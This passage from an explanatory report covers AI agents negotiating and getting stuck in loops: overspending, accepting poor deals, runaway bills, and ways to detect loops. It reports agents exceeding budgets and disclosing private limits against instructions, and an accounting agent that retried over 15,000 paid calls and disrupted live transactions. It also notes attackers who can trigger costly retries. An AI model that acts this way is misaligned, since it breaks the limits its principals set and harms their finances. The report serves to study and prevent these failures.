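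Buyers also exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, o3 in 2.7% and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%. No model overspent at the two largest budgets, so the average rates across the smaller budgets were higher. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who had $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and accepted.

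Agents that could afford the list price made a different mistake, which was that they tended to accept the first offer within their budget. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst budget levels, though part of that gap may exist because a buyer with less than the list price can only buy at a discount. Some older models even paid more than the list price when they had the money. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, although the prompt told buyers to keep it private unless necessary. Telling an assistant only the most it may spend is therefore risky, because it can end up paying that much.

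### The same models with stricter software

Some of these errors probably came from the software around the models. Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3 from the earlier study. Their agents could write whatever they liked, but a price counted only if an agent entered it as a formal offer. Agents used separate commands to accept, reject or quit, and the prompt required them to calculate their gain before accepting. All 25 pairings of buyer and seller models bargained over the same 600 listings, including 200 for which no price could satisfy both sides.

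Every model broke its limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations when a deal was possible. When no deal was possible, buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of negotiations, and sellers in between 0% (o3) and 2.3% (GPT-4.1). In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 exceeded its budget as a buyer in 2.2% of cases and o3 in 2.7%. The comparison is rough because the products and prompts differed, and GPT-4o may have misread some of the earlier conversations. Still, formal offers and a required calculation seem to prevent many mistakes, even without a better model.

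Agents can appear stuck when they have actually reached a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) first counted too many failures among agents that negotiated in free text, because their software missed some agreements. After correction, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports success rates of about 97% for one model and 93% for another. Both models reached 100% when they had to follow a fixed format for offers, but with 30 trials per condition, that improvement amounts to one or two negotiations.

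Among the Yale agents, the most successful model bargained hard, opening far from its limit and then conceding gradually. This earned it both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. The most accommodating buyer had the lowest share and the lowest rate. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe a larger contest they ran at MIT, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents that participants had designed. MIT Sloan reports that ruthless agents did not do best, although many participants had expected them to.

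These results are compatible because an agent that opens with an extreme offer can still make concessions, whereas a ruthless agent may never make any. An agent that concedes nothing multiplies the gap between the offers by 1. If its counterpart halves the gap each time, the loop gain is still 0.5 and the gap closes, but the counterpart makes all the concessions. The pair gets stuck if the counterpart reaches its limit before the gap closes and neither agent leaves.

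### Stronger models take longer but make better deals

The newer models in Liang and Xu's supply-chain study almost always reached agreement. A retailer's agent bought stock from a supplier's agent, and they had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. The study's main averages come from 2,160 of its 9,840 negotiations, in which nine models each bargained with a copy of themselves. The agents agreed in 98.9% of these and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, each made up of an offer and a response, while rational players would have needed 1.25.

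The benchmark is above 1 because only the retailer knows the level of demand. If the supplier moves first, its best opening offer is one that only a high-demand retailer will accept. A low-demand retailer makes a counteroffer, which takes a second round. If the retailer moves first, its offer reveals the level of demand and the supplier accepts at once.

| Models | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of surplus captured | Loss-making deals |
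|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The flagship models bargained longest and found the best contracts. If refusals had really destroyed value at the rates given in the prompts, all the agents together would have lost about a third of the surplus, mostly to delay. Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test because a round between agents takes seconds. Two extra rounds would make no difference to someone buying a bicycle, for example.

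Holding out can also earn a seller more. GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 also bargained for about 0.4 rounds longer as the seller than GPT-5-mini did. Companies may therefore make their assistants more persistent to get better prices. So far this has not caused stalemates between strong models. Liang and Xu also paired flagship models from different companies in 1,440 negotiations, and every one ended in agreement.

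Loss-making deals came almost entirely from two older models that do not reason before they answer. Of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, 36.2% ended in such a deal, although it had the lowest rate of overspending in the 2025 study. This is probably because the earlier task only required comparing a price with a budget, whereas a retailer had to work out its expected revenue from uncertain demand. A personal assistant may face the harder task too, since a $500 limit is easy to check unless the total depends on shipping, a trade-in and a subscription that renews next year.

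An agent can stay within its spending limit and still get a poor price. *E-Commerce Bench*, by Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), had 18 recent models run online shops for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers whose decisions followed fixed rules. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining the price down over the year.

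### Markets with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested agents in small markets among the company's employees. Each participant told Claude what they wanted to sell, at what price and how to negotiate. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in four parallel Slack channels, and the participants met to exchange the items. Two channels used only Claude Opus, while the other two mixed it with the smaller Claude Haiku. Liang and Xu note that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

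In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books, so they had to judge what their owners would enjoy reading. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked a pair of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners.

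Anthropic also reran the trading dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This limits what Ana can achieve by rewording her assistant's prompt. But both markets used agents from one maker trading among colleagues, which is an easier test than dealing with strangers.

### Polite loops and forbidden demands

Agents are more likely to get stuck when the other side has a condition they don't know about or can't meet. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) had a team of AI agents try to sell a research service to a simulated executive at a crypto fund. Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each message and voted on which draft to send. Fixed text patterns determined the executive's decisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only put those decisions into words.

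The sales team fell into what Nakatsu and Wang call a polite loop. Each message was fluent and relevant but repeated the approach that the executive had just rejected. To get a meeting, the team had to mention overworked analysts and offer extra capacity in the same message. None of its 20 messages did both in five runs without special guidance. Written rules and a supervising agent produced an acceptable first message in 3 of 10 runs. The other seven never recovered, though they had little time to, because software stopped each of them by about the fourth message.

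A compliance deadlock arises when the counterpart insists on something the agent must refuse. Here the executive demanded that the team sign a confidentiality agreement through a link, but the team's rules forbade using such links. Ana's assistant would be in the same position if Ben's refused to discuss the bicycle until it received a copy of her passport. Refusing more politely does not help, because the counterpart will accept only what the agent must refuse.

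All 15 runs of a harder scenario reached this point. In five, the software had no recovery step, and none led to a meeting. In another five, it erased the team's conversation history, cutting the context from several thousand characters to 76, and sent a prewritten message. All five led to a meeting. In the last five, a model wrote the recovery message, but an automatic check rejected every draft and substituted the prewritten one, which again led to a meeting each time. A model acting as reviewer had approved four of the five rejected drafts.

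The difference between 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 successful runs is less impressive than it looks. Nakatsu and Wang knew the executive's acceptance rules and wrote the fixed message to satisfy them. The five unsuccessful runs also ended as soon as the software detected the deadlock, so the model had no further chance to resolve it. The executive might have accepted some of the drafts that the automatic check rejected, because the check was stricter than the executive's own rules.

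Clearing the context cannot explain the success either, because the fixed message would have been the same with the full history in place, and each run ended once the executive answered it. A reset might still help an agent that has to write its own next message, since repetition in the context encourages more repetition, but this experiment did not test that. Ana's assistant also would not usually have a message that makes Ben's assistant drop its demand. A fixed message that ends the exchange or refers the matter to Ana would be more realistic.

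### Is endless haggling rare, or do the tests hide it?

The newer results suggest that strong models seldom haggle endlessly. Flagship models reached agreement in every negotiation in Liang and Xu's main set and in every one between models from different companies. *PieArena* (2026) puts leading agents at the level of MBA students in business-school negotiation exercises. The agents' negotiations lasted about three rounds on average, out of ten permitted, which suggests that they are not prone to stalemate.

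With a limit on rounds, researchers can count how often agents get stuck, because every stuck negotiation reaches the limit, but they can't see how long the agents would have continued. In Liang and Xu's main set, 24 negotiations reached the limit without a deal, and the agreement rates imply that 23 of those involved baseline models. If those 24 had run through an eight-hour night, each producing one message every 30 seconds, they would have produced about 23,000 messages. The 2,136 successful negotiations needed roughly four messages each, or about 8,500 in total. The stuck negotiations, one in 90, could therefore generate most of the traffic.

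The limit may also have made agreement more likely. Liang and Xu told both agents that bargaining would end after ten rounds and that neither would earn anything without a deal, which gave them good reason to concede in time. Ana's and Ben's assistants have no such deadline when they haggle by email. Some profitable contract also always existed in that study, so a model that simply tended to agree would have scored well on agreement. The 2025 buyers got stuck mostly when their budgets were low, including cases in which no deal was possible. Bergemann and colleagues did include cases with no possible deal, but they gave agents an explicit command for quitting and used models from 2025.

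Strong assistants will therefore probably settle an ordinary sale quickly. There is much less evidence about what they do when no deal is possible, there is no deadline, and the people they represent have given vague instructions such as "get me a good price". Those conditions are common in private life, and even a small failure rate would matter if each failed negotiation could run all night.

Agreeing too readily is the best documented of the three failures, and better models have not removed it. In Liang and Xu's study, poor terms in otherwise acceptable deals accounted for 63% of the surplus that agents failed to capture, failed negotiations for 24% and loss-making deals for 12%. These figures measure value lost to the two sides together, mostly through badly chosen contracts, so they aren't direct evidence that one side overpaid. But the 2025 buyers with large budgets, the accommodating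 buyers in the Yale tournament and the shopkeepers that never bargained down a familiar supplier all suggest that agents agree too readily. Microsoft found a similar weakness when assistants accepted poor meeting times.

The next problem is that assistants sometimes break limits. Small and older models did so often, reaching about one deal in five for the baseline group, while flagship models almost never did. Ordinary software can also check a simple limit before a purchase goes through. It is harder to judge whether $180 was a good price for Ben's bicycle, and Ana may never find out that her assistant could have bought it for $150.

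## How common are runaway loops, and what do they cost?

A long exchange between assistants gets more expensive as it goes on, because a language model normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Even so, two assistants thanking each other all night would use only roughly $10 to $200 of computing at late-2026 prices. The two best-known runaway bills were around $50,000 each, but in both cases the agents belonged to a single company.

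### The price of a long exchange

Suppose every message has *m* tokens. Before a model writes message number *k*, it reads the *k* − 1 messages that came earlier, which is (*k* − 1) × *m* tokens. Over *n* turns, the models on the two sides together read

*m* × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *m* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ≈ *mn*²/2

tokens, but they write only *m* × *n*. An exchange that lasts twice as long costs about four times as much to read.

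If Ana's and Ben's assistants send 1,000 messages of 200 tokens each, they write 200,000 tokens and read about 100 million. At one message every 30 seconds, the exchange takes a little over eight hours. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists that mid-priced model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The reading costs about $200 and the writing $2, and each side pays about half.

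Caching cuts the reading cost. The provider stores text that a model has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.10 per million tokens for stored text, a twentieth of the normal price. Storing a new message costs 1.25 times the normal price, and each assistant has to store the whole thread once. The total for both sides falls from $202 to about $13, though it still grows with the square of the thread's length.

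The cheaper storage lasts only five minutes, so caching helps fast loops more than slow ones. If the messages were ten minutes apart, the same exchange would take a week and every stored copy would expire before the next message. Reading would go back to costing $200, or $250 if the software kept paying to store the history each time. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage, which would avoid this.

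If each model reads only the last 20 messages, 1,000 turns require about 1,000 × 20 × 200 = 4 million tokens, and the total grows in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square. Shortening the history this way doesn't combine well with caching, because caching depends on the beginning of the text staying the same, and dropping the oldest message each time changes the beginning.

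| Model and method | Tokens read | Total for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, whole history, no caching | 100 million | $202 |
| Sonnet 5.5, whole history, cached | 100 million | About $13 |
| Sonnet 5.5, last 20 messages, no caching | 4 million | About $10 |
| Haiku 5.5, whole history, no caching | 100 million | About $40 |
| GPT-6 Luna, whole history, no caching | 100 million | About $10 |

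The prices in the last two rows come from *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026). Both small models start at $0.10 per million tokens read, but Haiku's price rises fivefold above 100,000 tokens. The thread reaches that length at message 500, and three-quarters of the tokens are read after that point. Luna's price doesn't rise until 272,000 tokens, which this thread never reaches. The Haiku figure assumes the higher price applies to every token read in a request longer than 100,000 tokens.

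The example leaves out some costs. An assistant also rereads its instructions and tool descriptions on every turn, and 10,000 tokens of those would add 10 million to the total. A model that reasons before answering may write far more than 200 tokens per turn. An extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per turn would raise the cost of Sonnet's output from $2 to $12, about as much as the cached reading.

Sonnet 5.5 accepts at most a million tokens of context, which this thread would fill after 5,000 messages, or about 42 hours. By then the thread would have cost roughly $5,000 without caching, or $265 with it. After that, requests fail unless the software shortens the history.

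Someone with a flat subscription would not normally receive such a bill, because the assistant's maker pays for the computing and so has a good reason to cap long exchanges. The relay between Ash and Flux used only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 60 cents even at Sonnet's price for the text it writes.

### Unbounded loops in published code

The largest search for loops so far examined programs instead of conversations. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for what they call infinite agentic loops. Each project was an application built around language-model agents, written in Python with one of eight common toolkits. An infinite agentic loop is a path through the program that can repeat with no effective limit and, each time, trigger model calls, trigger tool calls or lengthen the history.

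Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads the code without running it. It translates each project into a common format that records the loops, the model and tool calls, the places where the program adds to its history, and any limits, then connects these elements in a graph. Some of the connections don't appear as ordinary loops in the code, because a toolkit may pass messages between agents automatically. IAL-Scan searches the graph for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other, and keeps those that repeatedly reach a costly operation.

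For each remaining path, it works out what decides whether the program repeats the loop, and whether a limit covers the path. A loop that can end may still have no limit. In a project called bisheng, the program calls the model again as long as the model's output includes a request for a web search, adding each request to the history. The loop ends if the output has no such request, but nothing guarantees that this will happen. A limit also doesn't count if it is in the wrong place, such as a ten-turn cap on an inner conversation that an outer loop can restart indefinitely.

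The search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, discarded most of them as harmless, and the researchers checked the remaining 74 by hand. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six had limits that were hard to spot in the code.

The most common fault, with 17 cases, was retrying without a limit after an error. In a similar case, an assistant program from NVIDIA calls the model again whenever its answer is empty, each time adding an instruction to respond properly. Fourteen failures, in 13 projects, were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns, which is the closest match to two assistants thanking each other all night.

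At least 47 of the 6,549 projects have a fault, or about one in 140, but this doesn't measure how often loops happen. Hou and colleagues deliberately left out conversations that make no progress, since code alone can't reveal them. Two agents that kept trading Tuesday for Thursday under a limit of 1,000 turns would pass the check. The researchers also found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed by checking extra warnings from two other methods. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects with candidates, so nobody knows how many failures the other 6,285 contain. GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures in two repeat runs.

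A more basic gap for personal assistants is that IAL-Scan could examine both Ana's assistant and Ben's and find nothing wrong with either, even if the two would loop when they email each other. A program that answers each incoming email once contains no loop, and one forms only when a similar program is at the other end.

The researchers confirmed the failures by reading the programs, not by observing runaway loops, so some of the faults may never cause trouble. For example, the bisheng loop would stay short if the model always stopped searching after three attempts.

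### The $47,000 conversation

The most repeated story of a runaway conversation comes from GetOnStack, a startup. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the company's account. Four agents were researching market data for users. One asked a second for help, the second asked for clarification, and they went on like this for 11 days before anyone noticed. The team's costs came to $47,000 in four weeks.

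Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, attributes the story to an engineer named Teja Kusireddy. In Okodi's more vivid version, an analysis agent keeps expanding a report while a verification agent keeps finding new problems in it, until somebody opens an invoice. Okodi says these roles are illustrative, because the original account does not name the agents. Data Party THU, in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, retells the story in the first person with the same duration and total cost.

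The weekly costs were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658 rather than $47,000. Okodi attributes the remaining $21,342 to infrastructure and computing costs that the original account did not itemize. ZenML treats the full $47,000 as the cost of the loop.

The timing is also a problem. If the team stopped the 11-day loop at the end of the fourth week, it began in the third, so it can't explain why costs had already risen sevenfold in the second. Costs rose sevenfold again in the third week, but the formula predicts that the total cost of one persistent loop grows with the square of its length, not by a steady multiple. More people may have been using the system, or there may have been more than one loop. If these dates are right, the loop can account for at most the $24,640 spent in the last two weeks.

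A loop between two agents could cost about $18,400 in a week. At $2 per million tokens, that pays for reading 9.2 billion tokens. If the agents reread 100,000 tokens before each message, they would have to send 92,000 messages in the week, or one every six or seven seconds, which they can easily do.

All three versions go back to one company's account. That company was selling a product to prevent such failures, and Okodi was building one too. The claim that two agents kept asking each other for clarification for days is quite believable, since researchers have seen agents do similar things. The $47,000 figure is much less reliable, and it would be safer to say the loop cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

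### An agent stuck on an empty cell

*AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes a case with a similar bill, but it involved only one agent rather than a conversation between agents. Pogorelec (2026) covered the case in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a financial company's agent that looked for discrepancies in the company's accounts and could both read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions.

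This was the retry fault IAL-Scan found most often. The case comes from a security firm's report on its own field observations, so it is better evidence than the GetOnStack story, although neither the company nor the agent has been publicly named.

The agent's calls were also faster and more expensive than those in a chat between assistants would be. It made more than four calls a second at an average of about $3.30 each, which is more than Sonnet 5.5 costs to read a full context window. Two assistants that send one message between them every 30 seconds would need more than five days to make 15,000 calls.

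Bills often arrive too late to stop a loop. Amazon's cloud service records a model call within minutes but takes about a day to show the cost in billing data, according to InfoQ (2026). The accounting agent had done its damage long before then. Spending limits checked before each call are a better safeguard than bills.

### Costs that aren't on the computing bill

For an individual, the time lost to a runaway loop may be worth more than the computing. If Ana wakes up to 1,000 messages and glances at each for two seconds, she spends 33 minutes on an exchange that cost about $13 to produce. She could delete the thread unread, but she might lose a message that mattered.

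Commitments can cost far more than computing, and their size has little to do with the length of the exchange. In the bidding war over the concert ticket, ten rounds take the price from $100 to $265. If each bid is a 200-token message, those rounds cost about 12 cents to run on Sonnet 5.5, even without caching. Someone watching only the computing bill would not notice that the assistant had committed its principal to an extra $165.

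A loop also costs the other party money, even if that party didn't cause it. Suppose Ana's assistant uses Luna and Ben's uses Sonnet 5.5, both without caching. The 1,000 messages would then cost Ana's side about $5 and Ben's about $101, even if Ana's assistant kept the loop going. The difference is larger still when an AI agent exchanges messages with an out-of-office program, which sends its notices almost for free while the agent's side pays to reread them. Ada's customer-service agents had conversations of thousands of turns with such programs. At 200 tokens a message, reading a 2,000-turn conversation would cost the agent's side about $400 at Sonnet's full price, or $20 with caching.

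An attacker can exploit this imbalance. Hou and colleagues consider outsiders who can't change an agent's code but can send it a single document or request that keeps it retrying, with the owner paying for each retry.

### How often it happens

No costly runaway loop between two consumers' personal assistants is on record. The GetOnStack agents talked to each other but had one owner, the accounting agent was not talking to another agent, and Ada's agents were mostly answering simple autoresponders.

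Counts of AI incidents don't show how common runaway loops are. The security company Cyera collected 137 cases in which agents did damage, such as deleting data or losing money. Its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 19 cases of financial harm in its text but 10 in its chart. Both figures include trading losses as well as loops, so runaway bills were a small part of the 137 cases. But the collection contains only incidents that somebody noticed and made public.

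Loops between personal assistants could be fairly frequent and still go mostly unreported. Suppose ten million assistants each start ten exchanges a day, and one exchange in forty reaches another assistant. That makes 2.5 million exchanges between assistants every day. If one in a million of these ran all night, there would be two or three overnight loops a day, each costing a company, rather than the users, a few dollars. The assistants' maker might see the loops in its logs, but hardly anyone would write about them.

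Expensive loops are probably rare so far, because few pairs of people both have assistants and a loop that only exchanges courtesies costs little. Cheap loops are probably much more common than the published cases suggest. Ada's system alone catches thousands of automatic messages a week, any of which might otherwise have started a loop. The makers of Instinct, Muse and dots could show how common loops are by publishing how many of their assistants' conversations pass, say, 100 turns without a person taking part.

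## How can an assistant tell that it is in a loop?

An assistant can't tell from length alone that an exchange has become a loop. Two assistants planning a wedding might need a hundred messages, while the dinner exchange between Ana's and Ben's assistants was pointless from the fourth message on. Checking code before release can't find a loop that forms only between two assistants, so an assistant has to watch the exchange as it happens, and it knows only its own side's facts. If Ben's assistant keeps replying "let me check", Ana's can't tell whether Ben's assistant is waiting for him or repeating itself.

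The model has to judge an exchange it is taking part in, and the repetition that keeps it replying also makes a loop hard for it to notice. Ordinary software that measures the exchange from outside the model doesn't have this problem.

### Six signals

The table lists six possible measurements, starting with those that need the least understanding of the messages. Researchers have tested repetition and, to some extent, message counts, mostly on single agents doing coding or research tasks. The other four appear to be untested.

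| Signal | Loop it catches | Loop it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages since a person last took part | Persistent loop | Escalating loop that does its damage in a few messages |
| Messages or spending per hour | Branching loop | Persistent loop with long pauses |
| Repeated wording | Persistent loop in stock phrases | Livelock in fresh wording |
| Open points settled per round | Livelock | Escalating loop in which each concession looks like progress |
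| Gap between the two offers | Livelock over a price | Escalating loop between two buyers, who have no gap to close |
| Price or promise relative to an outside reference | Escalating loop | Persistent loop with no numbers in it |

Ana's assistant can reliably tell when Ana last took part, but not when Ben did, because his mail may look the same whether he or his assistant wrote it. Its count should restart whenever Ana writes or approves a message. A similar count would have prevented the false alarm over the agents Ash and Flux, because a person was prompting them.

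An assistant can learn more from whether its message rate is growing than from how high the rate is. If the number of messages per minute keeps doubling, the loop is branching, even if the total is still small. An assistant can also detect a persistent loop from its spending, though more slowly. The message rate in such a loop stays flat, but spending per hour climbs because the assistant keeps rereading a growing thread.

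To count settled points, an assistant needs a list of points to settle, such as the date, place and price for handing over a bicycle. Software can store the list, but a model has to decide when both sides have agreed on something. If they reopen a point, it should count as unsettled again. Otherwise, assistants that keep switching between Tuesday and Thursday would seem to make steady progress. The count can also mislead when the agreements are the problem. For example, each of Ash's growing concessions to the researcher it had named would have looked like a settled point.

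An assistant can measure the gap between the two sides' offers even when the principals' limits are secret, because both offers appear in the messages. Dividing each round's gap by the previous round's gap gives the loop gain. If the loop gain stays at 1 for several rounds, the two sides are stuck.

To detect a runaway price, an assistant needs a reference that its counterpart can't change. For the fly book, the price of a used copy would have worked. If the new copies started at around $100, an alarm set at ten times the used price would have gone off in the sixth round, long before the price reached a million dollars. The same method works for promises that can be measured, such as hours of work or months of free service.

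### Measuring repetition

The simplest test is to check for exact repeats. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to agents that use software tools. It counts a step as a repeat if an earlier step had the same tool call and the same result, ignoring differences in formatting. The test includes the result because checking a calendar twice is sensible if the calendar has changed. The coding agent OpenHands reports that it is stuck only after four identical pairs of call and result in a row.

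Conversations need a looser test. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The cognitive companion*, use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two messages share divided by the number that appear in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

"Have a lovely week" and "Have a wonderful week" share three words out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. But "Thank you" and "Much appreciated" share none and score 0, although they mean the same thing. An embedding model deals with this by converting each message into a list of numbers, or vector, so that messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software then compares two vectors **u** and **v** by their cosine similarity:

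cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the messages are unrelated.

It also matters which earlier message the software uses for comparison. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) contains a loop between two simulated colleagues, Naomi and Donovan, who are planning a team event. From turn 14 to turn 19 they alternate the same two sentences, thanking each other for their collaboration and partnership. Comparing each message only with the one just before it would pair two different sentences every time, while comparing it with the same speaker's previous message would give a perfect match.

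### Eight thank-yous, scored

Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants have just booked dinner in three messages and now thank each other eight times. Ben's assistant writes the odd-numbered turns. Ana's assistant raises an alarm when ten messages have passed without a person taking part, when a message's word overlap with any earlier thank-you reaches 0.72, or when four messages have passed since the two sides last settled something.

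| Turn | Message | Messages without a person | Highest word overlap | Messages since a point was settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thank you for booking the table! | 4 | None yet | 1 |
| 2 | You're welcome, it was no trouble at all. | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Thank you again, and have a wonderful week! | 6 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 4 | Thank you, and have a lovely week too! | 7 | 0.60 | 4 (alarm) |
| 5 | Thank you so much, you have a lovely week too! | 8 | 0.70 | 5 |
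| 6 | Thank you so much, that is very kind! | 9 | 0.31 | 6 |
| 7 | Thank you, that is very kind too! | 10 (alarm) | 0.67 | 7 |
| 8 | Thank you so much, that is very kind! | 11 | 1.00 (alarm) | 8 |

The settled-points signal is fastest, but it depends on a model detecting that nothing is left to arrange. The overlap test is slowest. It narrowly misses turn 5, which shares seven of ten distinct words with turn 4. It catches turn 8 only because the software compares that turn with turn 6 as well as turn 7. A threshold of 0.6 would have caught turn 4 but caused more false alarms.

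### A real negotiation that looks like a loop

Now suppose the two assistants are haggling over Ben's bicycle. Ana's assistant writes, "I can offer $120 for the bicycle, pickup on Saturday." Ben's replies, "I can accept $180 for the bicycle, pickup on Saturday." In each round, Ana's assistant raises its offer by $5, Ben's lowers its price by $5, and the rest of each message stays the same.

Ana's second offer shares 9 of 11 distinct words with her first, an overlap of 0.82, so the test raises an alarm at the third message. But the gap between the offers is shrinking from $60 to $50 to $40, and the two sides will meet at $150 in the seventh round. If Ana would pay up to $200 and Ben would take as little as $100, ending the exchange at the alarm would cost each of them $50.

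Two assistants that keep switching between Tuesday and Thursday would produce much the same overlap, since they also change only one word. But every pair of offers in the negotiation is new, while the argument over dates returns to the same pair of days in the third round. An exact-repeat rule like Chen and colleagues', applied to the two sides' positions instead of their wording, would flag only the argument over dates. Nobody appears to have tested this on assistants.

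Similar wording already causes false alarms in commercial software. *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)*, a user's report to the makers of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that was making progress. The editor kept stopping the agent for looping because the agent wrote similar text before each of several different actions.

### Why most alarms would be false

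Loops are probably rare, so even a good detector would mostly flag good exchanges. Suppose 1 exchange in 1,000 is a loop, and a detector catches every loop but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 exchanges it flags the one loop and about ten of the 999 good ones, so only one alarm in eleven is right. In general, if a fraction *p* of exchanges are loops, and the detector flags a fraction *r* of loops and *f* of good exchanges, the share of alarms that are right is

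*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If one exchange in a million were a loop, 2.5 million exchanges a day would include two or three loops. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of normal exchanges would also raise about 25,000 false alarms a day.

Checking repeatedly makes this worse. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a good exchange of 20 messages has an 18% chance of triggering at least one, so the 1% limit has to apply to whole exchanges. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) follows this approach with coding agents. It caps the share of successful runs that the monitor may wrongly stop, then catches as many failing runs as that cap allows.

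Counting messages first can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 99% of good exchanges finish within 20 messages, and the detector runs once, only on exchanges that go on longer. Of the original 1,000 exchanges, it would check about ten good ones and the one loop. If it wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it raises one false alarm for every ten loops it catches, instead of ten for every loop. This estimate is optimistic, because a long negotiation is more likely than a short one to repeat its wording, but it is still a strong reason to count messages before analyzing them.

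### How well detectors of repetition work

George, Ray and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*. They ran a stock-market application built from several AI agents 1,575 times and found 57 runs in which the agents repeated work without progress. They measured each detector's recall, the share of these runs it found, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were right.

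| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent sequences of steps | 88% | 30% |
| Outputs with a cosine similarity above 0.85 | 91% | 16% |
| Frequent sequences first, then similar outputs | 86% | 62% |

A sequence counted as unusually frequent if it occurred at least half a standard deviation more often than the average sequence. Similarity alone produced 267 false alarms, mainly because the embedding model gave similar embeddings to the price histories of two different companies. The test would have the same problem with the bicycle offers, where the numbers also matter most.

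The combined detector wrongly flagged about 2% of good runs. If 1 in 1,000 runs were a loop, it would raise about 23 false alarms for every loop it caught. It could do worse in real use, because George and colleagues report the thresholds that worked best on these same runs. They also analyzed the runs after the runs had finished, so the results don't show how early the detector would have raised an alarm.

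Word overlap detected loops poorly in the one negotiation test that used it. Nakatsu and Wang's simulated executive checked whether each sales message overlapped with the previous one by at least 0.72. The check never triggered in the 12 runs that ended in a polite loop, because the sales agents kept rewording the same approach. A rule that relied partly on counting consecutive rejections ended those runs instead.

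A detector also needs its own record of what has happened, because shortening the history that a model reads to save money removes the evidence of a loop. When Chen and colleagues deleted the latest tool call and its result from an agent's context, the agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when both were left in. Summarizing older history raised the share of runs with at least one repeat from 29.0% to 57.3%.

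Even a separate record can miss a loop. OpenClaw, the program that ran Ash and Flux, has a detector for repeated tool calls. When it can tell runs apart, it counts repeats only within each run, so that routine checks on a timer don't set off a false alarm. But if each incoming email starts a new run, a detector like this would miss two assistants that keep sending each other thank-you emails.

### Detecting failure while a conversation runs

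The best evidence on live conversations comes from Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*. They trained a small monitor to predict, turn by turn, whether a conversation would fail. One of their five datasets contains appointment-booking dialogs, in which many failures involve repetition or options that can't work. At its best setting, the monitor predicted the outcome correctly for 81% of these dialogs, compared with 73% for a large general-purpose model acting as judge. On customer-support conversations, both were correct about 87% of the time. These figures cover every kind of failure, so the accuracy for loops alone is unknown.

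In the failed booking dialogs, the first clear sign of failure came 84% of the way through on average. An assistant that must raise the alarm early will therefore often have to guess.

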